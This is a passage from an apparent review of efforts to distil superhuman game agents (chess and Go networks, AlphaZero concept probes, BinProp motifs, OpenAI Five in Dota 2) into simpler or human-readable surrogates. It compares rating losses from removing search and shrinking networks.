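The number of layers, or successive steps in a network's calculation, also mattered. Ruoss and colleagues compared networks with the same number of weights but different numbers of layers. The two-layer network solved 54.7% of puzzles, the four-layer network solved 40.5%, and those with eight or more layers solved about 80%. Extra layers may let a network work through a few moves internally, which a linear formula cannot do. Training problems probably also affected the comparison, since the four-layer network did worse than the two-layer one.

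### Why the ratings do not share a scale

An Elo rating is based on results against a particular group of opponents, so only differences within the same group have a clear meaning. Ruoss and colleagues' largest student network was rated 2,299 against programs but 2,895 against humans in Lichess blitz games, where each player has only a few minutes. They suggest that the ratings differ because humans resign losing positions that the network might fail to win, because the two groups' ratings are poorly calibrated against each other, and because programs punish tactical errors more severely.

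Stockfish's ratings vary even more. It was rated 2,706 in the tournament by Ruoss and colleagues, but *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (Dionisopoulos, Majamaki and Ammanabrolu, 2026) cites a rating of 3,652 from the Computer Chess Rating Lists in April 2026. The opponents, thinking times and Stockfish versions differed, so subtracting 2,299 from 3,652 would not reliably measure how much strength the student lost.

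The word "grandmaster" has a similar problem. Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026), in *Beyond Search-Imitation*, prefer "master" for these networks because their ratings come from online blitz or matches between programs, and nobody has tested them in slow games. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) reports that a Leela network without search beat one human player 5–0, but that player was rated just above 2,100. This is good evidence of strong play but does not establish grandmaster strength.

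### Later networks without search

Two students trained on Leela's self-play games did better with much less computation. In *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model*, Monroe and Chalmers (2024) played each of them 1,000 times against the largest student of Ruoss and colleagues and set that student's rating at 2,299, so the ratings are roughly comparable. Their network with 243 million weights was rated 2,347 when it played its most probable move and 2,385 when it evaluated the position after every legal move and chose the best. Playing the most probable move took about one-thirtieth of the older student's computation.

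Part of the improvement came from better representing how squares relate to each other. Most standard designs treat nearby items as closely related, but a bishop can affect a square on the other side of the board. In small networks, the better representation improved move prediction by 1.83 percentage points over a basic one, while doubling the number of weights improved it by about 1.5 points. As in the experiments with decision trees, the right features can improve predictions more than a larger model does.

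Monroe and Chalmers also describe a position that their network evaluated more accurately without search than Stockfish did with it. In a game against Stockfish, Leela was far behind but could build a fortress, a defensive position that the stronger side cannot break. The network gave the only drawing move a 92.8% probability and put the chance of a draw at 76.3%. Stockfish examined 11 billion positions and still evaluated the game as clearly won, but it ended in a draw. Monroe and Chalmers chose this example, so it does not show how often such cases occur, but it does show that an engine can keep some superhuman ability without search.

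Progress since then has been moderate. *CHSM8* (2026) reports ratings between 2,230 and 2,580 against Stockfish for several of the strongest recent networks without search. These include DeepMind's student networks and Maia-3, a network from *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) trained to predict human moves.

### Puzzles and whole games

A chess puzzle usually has one winning solution, so a puzzle score measures agreement in a selected set of critical positions. This should be more informative than average agreement but is still an unreliable guide to playing strength. Monroe and Chalmers's smallest network, with 6 million weights, solved 65.3% of puzzles and was rated 2,105. Ruoss and colleagues' 9-million-weight student solved 85.5% of the same puzzles but was rated lower, at 2,007.

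When Miłosz and colleagues trained a strong Leela network further on puzzles alone, it made the largest tactical gains in their study but lost about 260 Elo. It may have learned to play for a winning tactic in positions that had none. A researcher who judged a surrogate only by its moves in critical positions could therefore choose one that plays worse in the rest of the game.

The main experiment by Miłosz and colleagues addressed two problems with training a network to copy a search. First, the number of lines that a search gives to each move is only a rough guide to which move works best for a player that cannot search. Second, a network playing without search reaches different positions from the program that produced its training games. Ross and colleagues tried to solve this second problem with DAgger. Miłosz and colleagues instead let the network play against itself without search and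 rewarded it for winning, while keeping it close to the original policy.

After about 2,000 training steps, the network's puzzle score rose from 93.9% to 94.9%, and the share of mates in four moves it solved rose from 77% to 81%. Its playing strength stayed the same or improved slightly. In 71% of the original network's failures on puzzles, the correct move had been its second choice, so it already had some of the knowledge needed to solve them. But the small gain in strength suggests that correcting the training method alone will not make up for the lack of search, at least with this much training.

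### What removing search costs and what shrinking costs

Braun's experiment allows the clearest comparison between the two kinds of simplification, because it measures both on one scale. The full network has 6.32 million weights and learned by self-play for two and a half days. Its rating rose steadily with the number of lines it searched per move:

| Lines searched per move | Elo |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1,658 |
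| 100 | 2,456 |
| 1,000 | 2,925 |
| 10,000 | 3,114 |
| 100,000 | 3,251 |

The first hundred lines added 798 points, while the last tenfold increase added only 137. Removing all search from the strongest version made it 1,593 points weaker.

Braun then trained a student with about 470,000 weights, 13.4 times fewer than the full network, on stored positions and search results from the full network's training. With 100,000 lines per move, the student's rating was 2,873, which was 378 points below the full network with the same amount of search. The small network with search was 1,215 points stronger than the full network without it.

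Braun does not give a rating for the student without search, so the two losses cannot simply be added. Each match had only 100 games, and the rating also depended on the opponent. With 100 lines per move, for example, the full network's rating was 2,328 against Stockfish 13 limited to 5,000 positions per move, and 2,456 when the limit was 10,000. These uncertainties are much too small to change which of the two figures, 378 or 1,593 points, is larger.

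Other experiments measure one type of loss at a time. The rows of the following tables use different scales, so only differences within a row are meaningful.

| Removing search | With search | Without search | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero, Go | 5,185 | 3,055 | 2,130 |
| AlphaZero, chess, 400 lines | 2,502 | 1,620 | 882 |
| Braun, chess, 100,000 lines | 3,251 | 1,658 | 1,593 |
| ChessLFM, chess | 2,001 | 1,687 | 314 |

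| Shrinking the network | Times smaller | Larger network | Smaller network | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruoss and colleagues, no search | 30 | 2,299 | 2,007 | 292 |
| Monroe and Chalmers, no search | 40 | 2,347 | 2,105 | 242 |
| Braun, 100,000 lines | 13.4 | 3,251 | 2,873 | 378 |

The AlphaZero ratings come from the first version of the paper by Ruoss and colleagues, which they later revised. Those tests removed the value network along with the search. When AlphaZero instead used its value network to compare the positions after each legal move, its rating was 1,853, which reduced the loss from 882 to 649 points. Part of the loss that seemed to come from removing search therefore came from removing the value network.

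ChessLFM, a network with 231 million weights, gained much less from search than the other programs, although its search took about 30 times as long per move. Two networks from CHSM8 remained about 50 to 70 points stronger than ChessLFM even when only ChessLFM could search. A better network can outweigh search, and how much search adds depends on how well the program uses it.

Ruoss and colleagues provide the cleanest comparison of network sizes because all three of their students learned from the same data. Monroe and Chalmers trained their smaller network on about a tenth as many games as their larger one, so part of its drop in strength may be due to the data. In both cases, a network 30 or 40 times smaller lost less than 300 rating points.

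Losses may not stay this modest in models simple enough for a person to read. Braun's student is the smallest network in the table, and it has about 47,000 times as many weights as one of the ten-feature linear models that Press and Golubev fitted to Stockfish. The experiments do not cover sizes between these two, and strength could fall much faster in that range.

### Using more search to compensate for a simpler model

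A smaller network evaluates positions faster, so it can search more lines in the same time. Braun tested this with an earlier student 13.2 times smaller than its teacher. When both searched 64 lines per move, the student was 291 points weaker. The student could search 186 lines in the time the teacher took to search 64, which reduced the gap to 166 points. The two were about equally strong when the student searched 850 lines and the teacher searched 64.

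How well this trade worked depended on the search depth. When Braun gave another student and its teacher the same number of lines, the student's deficit grew from 176 points at 25 lines to 258 points at 250. The teacher gained more from the extra search because its network was better. A better network can improve even a very strong engine. Monroe and colleagues report that their new network design added more than 100 Elo to Leela with its full search.

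Search could also make a readable evaluation stronger. Ruoss and colleagues note that IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, combined a large store of human chess knowledge with a powerful search. Its victory shows that human-written rules combined with computer search can beat the best human player. However, Deep Blue was not a surrogate, because its developers did not extract its chess knowledge from a superhuman agent.

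Matilda, a more recent program in CHSM8's comparison, takes possible moves from Maia-3 and uses Stockfish to choose between them. Its rating was about 3,009, more than 400 points above the strongest group of networks without search. A list of moves that humans might play therefore often includes one strong enough for that level, although it might not include a move as rare as move 37. Much of the remaining difficulty is in choosing the best of the plausible moves.

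An engineer could accept a surrogate that combines a readable evaluation with a large search, since it might keep much of the agent's strength. It would be less useful to a player who wants to learn. The player could read how the program scores each position, but the program might choose a move by comparing thousands of continuations that the player never sees.

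## Human-readable concepts fitted to chess and Go engines

To learn from a program's evaluation, a player needs it in familiar terms, such as material, king safety or territory. These are concepts, properties of a position that people can name or learn to recognise. Researchers have looked for concepts among the numbers inside a network and built surrogates that add up concepts to predict the program's evaluation. The part of the evaluation that the concepts fail to predict would include any strategy that people have no words for, along with whatever the program works out by calculation.

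### Finding concepts inside AlphaZero

AlphaZero learned chess without seeing a human game, so its network might judge positions in terms that no player would recognise. The preprint *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021) warns that people might then understand little of even a faithful explanation. In the version published under the same title, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), including former world chess champion Vladimir Kramnik, tested whether the network contains human concepts.

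The network processes a position in 20 successive blocks. After each block, a long list of numbers, called activations, represents the position. The researchers defined a concept as a function that turns a position into a number. For example, the function for "the player to move has both bishops" gives 1 if true and 0 if not. They took some concepts from the evaluation function of Stockfish 8 and wrote another 116 themselves.

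For each concept and each block, they trained a probe, a linear formula that predicts the concept from the activations:

predicted concept = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + b

Here the z's are the activations, and the researchers chose the weights w and the constant b to make the predictions as accurate as possible. They left the network unchanged. They trained most probes on 100,000 positions from human games and tested them on 30,000 others. For concepts with a range of values, the score is r², which is 1 for perfect prediction and 0 for a probe that does no better than always guessing the average.

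A good score could mean only that the concept is easy to read from the board. To check, the researchers also trained probes on the raw description of the position and on the activations of an untrained network, and those probes usually did badly. For many concepts, the score stayed low until about 32,000 of the million training steps, then rose quickly. In the trained network, scores typically rose through the early blocks and levelled off by about the tenth. AlphaZero's network had therefore learned to compute information about many human concepts, including whether a king is in check and whether the opponent threatens mate.

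AlphaZero's network did not always match Stockfish's concepts more closely as AlphaZero got stronger. Stockfish's measure of threats became easier to read from the network at first, then harder. After about 100,000 training steps, Stockfish's material score also became harder to predict from the network's later blocks. AlphaZero may have developed its own, better version of these concepts, or it may have stored the same information in a form that a linear probe cannot read.

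### Predicting AlphaZero's evaluation

A concept can be present in a network without affecting its decisions. A probe shows only that someone could work out the concept from the activations, and McGrath and colleagues acknowledge that this is a correlation. They therefore also fitted a surrogate to the output of the value network:

predicted value = tanh(w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + b)

The c's are now the concepts themselves, calculated from the board, and tanh maps the sum to the range from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. When the only concepts were the differences in the number of pawns, knights, bishops, rooks and queens, the fitted weights approached the piece values that beginners learn after about 128,000 training steps.

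A second version used six broader concepts from Stockfish: material, space, mobility, king safety, threats and imbalance (an adjustment to piece values based on the combination of pieces present). Material and space had measurable weights after 2,000 steps. Mobility, king safety and threats had measurable weights only after 8,000 steps, and their weights stayed small until about 32,000.

Imbalance illustrates the difference between a network containing a concept and using it. A probe could read imbalance from the early blocks but not from the last one, and its weight in the surrogate was almost zero. The network apparently computed something related to imbalance early on but probably did not use it directly to evaluate the position.

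A large weight in the surrogate does not prove that the engine uses the concept either. The weight on king safety may reflect the effect of a correlated concept such as piece activity, just as the weight on race in ProPublica's model of COMPAS scores may have reflected the effect of other variables correlated with race. A stronger test would change only the activations that represent king safety and measure whether the engine's evaluation changes.

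Before seeing the other results, Kramnik studied games between versions of AlphaZero from four points in training. The version from step 32,000 won all 100 games against the one from step 16,000, which he thought had only a crude understanding of material. The version from step 64,000 beat the 32,000-step version with 79 wins, 20 draws and one loss, and he attributed most of the difference to king safety. Material and king safety gained weight in the surrogate in the same order, so these concepts probably describe something that matters in play.

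Kramnik thought that the version from step 128,000 was much better at judging which attacks would succeed. This next improvement is harder to put into a surrogate, because knowing the term "king safety" is not enough to tell a sound attack from an unsound one.

### Interactions between stones in Go

Researchers can also break down an evaluation without choosing concepts in advance. In 2023, Huilin Zhou, Quanshi Zhang and colleagues did this for a network that evaluates Go positions. They divided its output into interactions, the contributions that sets of stones make together.

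The usual way to calculate an interaction is to remove stones and see how the output changes. Let v(T) be the network's output when only the stones in set T remain. For two stones a and b, the interaction is

I(a, b) = v(a, b) − v(a) − v(b) + v(no stones)

Suppose the output is 0 with neither stone, 0.1 with a alone, 0.2 with b alone and 0.7 with both. The interaction is 0.7 − 0.1 − 0.2 + 0 = 0.4, so the two stones together are worth 0.4 more than their separate values suggest. For a larger set S, the formula adds and subtracts the outputs for all its subsets:

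I(S) = Σ (−1)^(|S| − |T|) v(T), summed over every subset T of S

Here |S| is the number of stones in S. The interactions of all the subsets of a position add up to exactly the network's output. In the example, 0 + 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.4 = 0.7. This equality holds for every position that can be made by removing some of the chosen stones.

The exact match follows from the algebra. The same formula would match a network with random weights just as well, so the match is no evidence that the interactions correspond to ideas in Go. An exact match also needs one term for every possible set of stones. Ten stones give 1,024 terms, and 36 stones, about as many as were on the board when AlphaGo played move 37, give nearly 69 billion, too many for anyone to read. If most of the terms are close to zero, researchers can drop them and keep a short list, but the match is then only approximate.

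The large terms may still be hard to interpret. A player might recognise that two stones protect each other from being cut apart, but could not learn this from the number 0.4, and might see no meaning in a set of six scattered stones. Removing stones can also produce positions that would never arise in a game, and the network's evaluation of these may be unreliable.

### Rules for chess tactics

Some surrogates use concepts to choose a move rather than to evaluate a position. In *Towards the Automatic Synthesis of Interpretable Chess Tactics*, Krishnan and Martens (2022) adapted seven patterns from PAL, a 1992 program that learned chess patterns as logical rules. A rule for a fork, for example, suggests a move after which one piece attacks both the enemy king and another piece, if such a move exists.

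They tested the rules on 325,830 positions from online games and measured how much worse each suggested move was than an engine's preferred move, according to that engine's evaluation. The strong engine was Stockfish 14, and the weak one was an early version of Maia that imitates players rated about 1,100. Both could look only one move ahead. A lower figure in the table means that the engine rated the suggested moves closer to its preferred ones.

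| Rule | Share of positions where it applies | Error according to Stockfish | Error according to Maia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threaten a piece | 96% | 379 | 9.2 |
| Give check | 45% | 549 | 4.0 |
| Fork | 32% | 676 | 4.7 |
| Discovered check | about 0% | 339 | 18.6 |
| Discovered threat | 96% | 376 | 1.2 |
| Skewer | 22% | 748 | 5.4 |
| Pin | 79% | 526 | 4.9 |
| Random legal move | 100% | 328 | 8.3 |

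Maia, an engine that imitates beginners, rated five of the seven rules better than random moves, and Krishnan and Martens concluded that the rules resemble a beginner's play. They did not have the rules play any games, so this conclusion rests on Maia's ratings and not on a measurement of strength.

Every rule scored worse than random play when Stockfish evaluated the moves, but the comparison may be unfair. A rule could suggest up to three moves, and the measure adds their errors, weighting the second at 63% and the third at 50%. Three equally bad suggestions therefore have 2.13 times the error of one. If the random baseline made only one suggestion, as the paper's description implies, the added errors could account for the whole difference between the fork rule and random play.

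The rules also leave out the consequences of a move. A rule that suggests giving check would do so even if the opponent could capture the checking piece on the next turn. A human player who knows the word "fork" also works out whether the fork will succeed.

Krishnan, Potts and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Explainable Representations of Complex Game-playing Strategies*, learned similar rules from 1,297 moves by beginners. On 100 further examples, the rules imitated beginners better than random moves did. Neither experiment extracted rules from a superhuman player's choices, so their weak results provide little evidence about whether such rules could exist.

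### BinProp and the test of nearby positions

Press and Golubev used a method called BinProp, short for "binary properties", to find the ten properties in their linear models of Stockfish. In BinProp, language models write the concepts, called motifs, as short Python functions that take a position and return True or False.

The search for motifs begins with 100,000 winning positions, in which Stockfish puts the player to move ahead by 1.25 to 2.5 pawns, and 100,000 losing positions, in which that player is behind by the same margin. The language model proposes a motif, and a program tests it on both sets. For example, "the player to move is ahead in material" is true in 61.5% of the winning positions and 5.5% of the losing ones, a difference of 56 percentage points. BinProp keeps a motif if the difference is more than one percentage point and the motif does not overlap too much with a better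 one. The result is returned to the language model, which proposes another motif, and this repeats for 100 rounds.

BinProp explains why one move is better than another by comparing positions that Stockfish calculates several moves after each. It chooses motifs that are usually true of the positions following the better move and usually false of those following the worse one.

A motif can easily separate two groups of positions for a trivial reason. In one example, "Black has a pawn on d6" is true after the better move and false after the alternative, although the pawn has little to do with Black's advantage. Press and Golubev catch such motifs with nearby negatives, which they make by following the line after the better move and replacing a later move with a weaker one that loses the advantage. The resulting position looks much like the good ones, and the pawn motif is still true because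 Black still has the pawn on d6, whereas a useful motif should be false.

Each motif is tested on 24 positions that the language model has not seen: eight good positions, eight that follow the worse move and eight nearby negatives. The motif's score is the lowest of its three accuracies, so a motif that is right about the first two groups but wrong about every nearby negative scores zero. The scores are averaged over 100 test positions in each game and used to compare BinProp with simply asking the same language model for motifs.

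| Language model | Chess, asked directly | Chess, BinProp | Go, asked directly | Go, BinProp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 0.031 | 0.296 | 0.159 | 0.314 |
| Opus 5 | 0.049 | 0.291 | 0.190 | 0.301 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.085 | 0.254 | 0.181 | 0.303 |
| GLM-5.2 | 0.051 | 0.233 | 0.141 | 0.299 |
| Kimi-K3 | 0.079 | 0.216 | 0.141 | 0.274 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.173 | 0.214 | 0.051 | 0.149 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.062 | 0.205 | 0.245 | 0.300 |
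| Qwen3.5 | 0.102 | 0.174 | 0.109 | 0.264 |

BinProp improved every score in the table, although DeepSeek's gain in chess is small enough that it could be due to chance. The strongest language models did worst in chess when asked directly. One of Fable 5's motifs was a White queen on d1 and a Black queen on a5. BinProp's motifs for Go included rough estimates of territory from nearby stones and counts of stones in groups close to capture.

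BinProp also did better than an earlier method for generating commentary from concept probes like those of McGrath and colleagues. That method ranks 21 concepts found in Leela's network and gives the top five to a language model. It scored 0.051 with Fable 5 as the language model.

The gains did not extend to every other game. In draughts, Fable 5 fell from 0.355 to 0.241, while the other seven models improved.

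### What a score of 0.3 means

A motif whose True or False output was decided by a coin toss for each position would be right about half the time in each group of eight, and the lowest of its three accuracies would average about 0.35. This is higher than any score in the table, so a score of 0.296 does not mean that the motifs explain 30% of Stockfish's advantage.

The motifs still contain more information than a coin flip. Positions from the same game share most of their pieces, so a real concept such as "ahead in material" is often true in all 24 positions or in none. It then misclassifies at least one whole group and scores zero. A coin flip avoids this only because its result varies between similar positions. The low averages therefore show that most motifs cannot distinguish a good position from a nearby bad one, but the scale is a poor measure of how much a motif explains. Motifs that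 vary more might also score higher without being more meaningful.

Press and Golubev checked the scores in a way that avoids this problem. They built linear models from many different sets of ten motifs and gave each model pairs of unseen positions, one reached through Stockfish's best move and the other through a worse move. They then counted how often each model preferred the better position. Models built from sets with higher motif scores agreed with Stockfish more often, which supports using the scores to compare sets of motifs. The correlation was 0.66, which is not the rate at which the models agreed with Stockfish.

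Fifteen titled chess players, none of them a grandmaster, also compared the explanations without knowing which method had produced them. They preferred BinProp's in 59.9% of 232 choices, with a 95% confidence interval from 48.5% to 70.9%, so the result is compatible with no preference. Two players who saw the same pair of explanations agreed only 63% of the time. On questions where everyone agreed, they preferred BinProp's in 74.6% of choices, but the interval was wider, from 48.4% to 94.7%.

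The players could judge whether an explanation made sense to them, but they are much weaker than Stockfish and might reject a correct idea that was unfamiliar. A model can also choose a good move and explain it wrongly, as LoGos, a language model that plays good Go moves, sometimes did in a 2026 test.

It is also unclear which parts of BinProp produce the improvement. In shorter runs, Fable 5, Opus 5 and GPT-5.5 scored higher when they proposed each motif without seeing earlier results. The formula for choosing motifs did no better overall than choosing randomly among those that fitted the example positions. Removing the check for that fit, however, lowered Qwen's score from 0.178 to 0.016.

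The best motifs can be hard to read. Nineteen of Fable 5's 20 chess motifs combine several ideas. One requires level or better material, a king that is not in check, no pieces that the opponent can profitably capture, and at least one of six advantages, such as a weak enemy pawn, a trapped piece or a strong attack on the king. A player could follow each part, but the whole motif is closer to a checklist than to a concept. Opus 5 scored almost as well with 30 motifs, 20 of them built on a single idea each, so the complexity may be unnecessary.

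Press and Golubev say that their score does not measure whether an explanation reproduces the engine's internal reasoning. BinProp uses only positions and evaluations, so an inspector could not use the motifs to determine how the engine reached its decision.

Their analysis of move 37 has the same limitation. They compared AlphaGo's move with KataGo's three highest-ranked alternatives and continued each line for eight moves. Three existing Go motifs were true after move 37 and false after the alternatives. These motifs describe, in terms a player can check, what the move may have achieved. They can't show why AlphaGo chose it, because a search through dozens of motifs would probably find some difference between any four lines of play, and the evaluations came from KataGo, a different program.

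### The part that concepts leave out

Simple concepts work well in positions where one side is clearly ahead. A rule that called a position winning whenever the player to move had more material would correctly classify 78% of the 200,000 positions in BinProp's chess collection. But a club player also judges most such positions correctly. A superhuman engine's advantage lies more in choosing between positions that look about equal, and the named concepts do much worse there.

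Some of what these concepts miss is calculation. McGrath and colleagues examined the positions where their probe for Stockfish's total score made its largest errors. In all 12 extreme cases where the probe favoured White too much, White could take Black's queen as part of an exchange. They suggest that Stockfish's evaluation function can ignore unfinished captures because its search continues until an exchange is over, while AlphaZero's network has to predict the result because its search may stop halfway through. If so, these errors come from a short calculation that a player could follow and don't involve a new strategic idea.

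BinProp avoids this problem by testing only quiet positions, in which neither king is in check and no immediate tactic wins material. Unfinished exchanges are therefore a less likely explanation for its low scores. Slower plans may still need calculation, since a small change in the position can determine whether a plan works.

Another part may be due to chance in training. McGrath and colleagues trained AlphaZero four times and compared which replies each version preferred as Black in the Ruy Lopez, a common chess opening. Many strong players consider the two main replies equally good.

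| Black's reply | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knight to f6 | 5.5% | 92.8% | 88.9% | 7.7% |
| Pawn to a6 | 89.2% | 2.0% | 4.6% | 85.8% |

Each network strongly favored one reply, but the favored reply differed between networks. A surrogate that failed to reproduce such a preference would score lower on action agreement without necessarily losing any strategy. A single network's choice might result from the random numbers that training started from rather than from any deep reason.

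AlphaZero may also use strategy that nobody has named. The probes' scores level off or fall in the second half of its network, so the later blocks must be doing something that the chosen concepts do not describe. McGrath and colleagues used non-negative matrix factorisation to divide the activations into recurring patterns without naming any concepts first. They could interpret several patterns, but most of those in the later blocks remained unexplained. Some may just be steps in choosing a move, while others may be concepts that people could learn. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), Schut, Tomasev and colleagues report extracting some such concepts and teaching them to grandmasters.

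Researchers could help separate these causes by fitting the same concept-based model to several networks trained from different starting points, with and without a short search added to the model. Errors that disappeared with search would suggest calculation as the cause, and errors that appeared for only one network would suggest an accident of training. Errors that remained for every network, even with search, would be the best places to look for an unnamed strategy. None of these studies made that comparison, so they do not show how much of the remainder each cause explains.

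## OpenAI Five and Dota 2

Andrulis and colleagues credited OpenAI Five with handling every difficulty on their list, including the hidden information and teamwork that chess and Go lack.

In Dota 2, two teams of five defend bases in opposite corners of a square map. Each player controls one character, called a hero, and collects gold and experience to make it stronger. A team wins by destroying the main building in the enemy base. Each team sees only the parts of the map near its own heroes, buildings and other units.

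### How the system works

*Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes the OpenAI program that beat OG, the reigning world champions, 2–0 on 13 April 2019. Five copies of one neural network, which has 159 million weights, control the five heroes. The copies receive almost the same inputs, plus a signal that identifies the hero each one controls. Most of the weights belong to an LSTM, a type of network with a memory. The memory is a list of numbers, called the hidden state, that the LSTM updates at each decision. Each hero has its own hidden state.

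The network receives about 16,000 numbers describing the game, including the health, position and movement speed of each visible unit, rather than the image on the screen. It acts on every fourth frame, or 7.5 times a second, making about 20,000 decisions per hero in a 45-minute game. An action combines a basic command, such as "attack", with details such as the target. In the games against OG, a hero had about eight basic commands available on average. With the details included, the average number of available actions ranged from 8,000 to 80,000, depending on the hero.

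OpenAI Five trained for 180 days, spread over ten months. It played 80% of its games against its current version and the rest against older ones. Unlike AlphaGo, it does not search ahead. OpenAI later trained a second agent, Rerun, from scratch in two months. Rerun won more than 98% of its games against the final OpenAI Five, so even a perfect copy of OpenAI Five would lose almost every game to it.

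The matches used only 17 of the game's 117 heroes and left out items that let a player control several units at once. Human-written rules also decided which items a hero bought, which abilities it improved, which items it kept ready for use and where the team's courier went. A surrogate fitted to OpenAI Five's purchases would therefore mostly recover the human-written purchasing rules.

Another program chose the heroes before each game. It used the network's predicted chance of winning for all 4,900,896 possible match-ups and picked the hero that did best against the opponent's strongest replies. Irpan (2019) notes that this works only with a small pool of heroes and that the full pool would need a learned method.

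### Correcting the 2020 figures

The position paper describes OpenAI Five's task with three claims that differ from OpenAI's own account.

| | Andrulis and colleagues | Berner and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions per hero in a game | Up to 80,000 | About 20,000 |
| Available actions | Up to 170,000 | 8,000 to 80,000 on average, depending on the hero |
| Rewards during training | None that matter until the end of the game | Frequent rewards for gold, kills, buildings and other events |

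The first figure, 80,000, seems to be the number of frames, not decisions. OpenAI's earlier description of the project gives it as the frame count for a 45-minute game. The figure of 170,000 actions also appears in press reports such as GamesBeat's *OpenAI’s Dota 2 bot defeated 99.4% of players in public matches*. These two corrections hardly affect the argument, because Dota 2 still has far more actions and decisions than Go.

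OpenAI's developers chose the rewards for OpenAI Five at the start of the project, using their own knowledge of the game. For example, each hero gained 5 points for a win and lost 1 point for dying. In a smaller experiment, an agent rewarded only for the final result still learned to beat a hand-written program, but it learned much more slowly.

AlphaGo's self-play rewarded only the result of each game. OpenAI Five's developers also rewarded the immediate effects of some moves. It may sometimes have made a move because of these rewards, and Berner and colleagues think they probably influenced its style. Someone who found a surprising habit in a simplified model of OpenAI Five would have to ask whether it helps to win games or only earned rewards in training.

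### Hidden information and memory

A simple surrogate chooses an action from the current state, but OpenAI Five also uses its memory. Suppose that a hero meets an enemy near a forest, and that the agent attacks in 60% of such cases and retreats in the rest, depending on what happened earlier. A surrogate that sees only the present does best by always predicting an attack, and it will be wrong 40% of the time. In general, with o for what the surrogate can see and a for the agent's action,

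highest possible agreement = average over o of max Pr(a | o), with the maximum taken over all actions a

This limit applies to a surrogate of any size. Two full sets of 16,000 numbers will rarely be identical, but a readable surrogate would use only a few of those numbers, so many different situations would give it the same input.

OpenAI Five also picks its actions at random, according to the probabilities its network assigns. Two copies with identical memories can therefore choose differently, and even a perfect model of the agent would not match its choices 100% of the time. Comparing the model's probabilities with the agent's would be a better test.

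The inputs do make part of the simplification easier. Most have a clear meaning, unlike the unnamed features in the MsPacman trees, and some already summarise the past. For example, the network receives each enemy hero's last known position and the time since its own team last saw that hero. A researcher could add other summaries, such as how often an enemy has visited one part of the map, but would have to guess which ones the agent's memory holds.

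### Teamwork

An attack may succeed only if several heroes join it. If five surrogates each make the agent's choice 90% of the time and their errors are independent, all five will match it only 59% of the time. A hero left attacking alone when the other four retreat will probably die, even if those four copied the agent correctly.

The way OpenAI shared out rewards also makes individual actions harder to explain. If ρ is the reward a hero earned and ρ̄ is the team's average, the hero received

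r = (1 − τ)ρ + τρ̄

OpenAI called τ, the weight on the team's average reward, "team spirit" and raised it from 0.3 to 1 during training. If one hero earns 5 points and the other four earn none, the team average is 1. With τ at 0.3, that hero receives 3.8 points and each teammate receives 0.3. With τ at 1, all five receive 1 point, so a hero gains as much from a teammate's success as from its own. A surrogate that rated actions only by their effect on the hero's own gold and health would not capture why the hero sometimes sacrifices itself.

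*MAVIPER* extends the VIPER method to teams by growing the agents' decision trees together. While building one agent's tree, the algorithm predicts the other agents' actions from estimates of their trees.

OpenAI reports that OpenAI Five could play alongside humans even though it had trained only with copies of itself. Researchers could therefore let a surrogate control one of the team's five heroes and measure how much worse the team played, which would distinguish poor individual play from poor coordination.

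### Long horizons

Training gives less weight to distant rewards. Each step of 0.133 seconds multiplies a future reward by a factor γ, and Berner and colleagues define the horizon as

H = 0.133 seconds / (1 − γ)

OpenAI Five's final horizon was 840 seconds, or 14 minutes, meaning that a reward 14 minutes away counted for about 37% as much as an immediate one. An agent with a three-minute horizon became stronger when its training continued with horizons of six to twelve minutes. Some of OpenAI Five's decisions must therefore depend on effects many minutes later.

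This makes critical states hard to find. About five minutes into the first game against OG, OpenAI Five lost three heroes in quick succession, and its predicted chance of winning fell. The mistake could have been any of the choices its heroes made beforehand, and a team makes 2,250 choices a minute. VIPER normally uses Q-values to find the damaging ones, but OpenAI Five estimates only the value of a state, not of each action.

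Rare decisions can also be among the most important. Teleporting moves a hero across the map and can change the course of a game, but heroes do it so rarely that OpenAI's developers feared the network would learn it badly. They gave the choice of teleport target its own output so that the much more common choices in fights would not dominate its training. A surrogate trained to copy all actions equally would have the same trouble learning rare actions.

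A surrogate that agreed with the agent 99.9% of the time would still differ from it about 20 times per hero in each game, or 100 times per team. One of those differences could be a bad teleport that loses a fight.

No one appears to have published a readable surrogate of OpenAI Five, so the claim by Andrulis and colleagues remains untested on the agent they called the most complex.

### Forecasting the agent's next objective

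Raiman, Zhang and Wolski (2019), in *Long-Term Planning and Situational Awareness in OpenAI Five*, tried to read the agent's plans from its memory. They trained small neural networks to use a hero's hidden state to forecast events such as the destruction of a tower, a defensive building that protects the way to the base. The networks also forecast kills, deaths and the places the hero would reach.

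For each event, the training target at step t was

y(t) = max(γ × y(t + 1), x(t))

where x(t) is 1 if the event happens on the next frame and 0 otherwise. With γ at 1 − 1/900, the target is 0.78 for an event 30 seconds away, 0.61 at 60 seconds and 0.47 at 90 seconds. The agent trained on pieces of games lasting only 34 seconds, so the result was often still unknown at the end of a piece. In those cases, the researchers used the forecast at the end of the piece to set the earlier targets.

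Raiman and colleagues tested the forecasts on 1,000 self-play games, using hidden states from different points in training. Forecasts of the team's own objectives stopped improving after about 10,000 of the 56,000 versions of the agent, while forecasts of the enemy's objectives improved until the end. Later versions also allowed forecasts further in advance. The researchers conclude that the agent plans its objectives 30 to 90 seconds ahead.

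The games against OG provide some examples. In the first, the predictors forecast an attack on the towers in the middle of the map, and 55 seconds later the team was about to carry it out. In the second, they forecast an attack on a tower at the top of the map and later added one inside the enemy base. An enemy hero then came to defend the second tower, and the predictors stopped forecasting a continued attack.

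These forecasts show that the hidden state contains information about what will happen next, but that information need not be a plan. A spectator who saw five strong heroes near a weak tower could also predict that it would fall. The predictors successfully forecast enemy objectives too, even though the agent does not decide what its opponents do. Raiman and colleagues did not compare their predictors with ones that used only the current observation, so it is unclear how much the agent's memory improved the forecasts.

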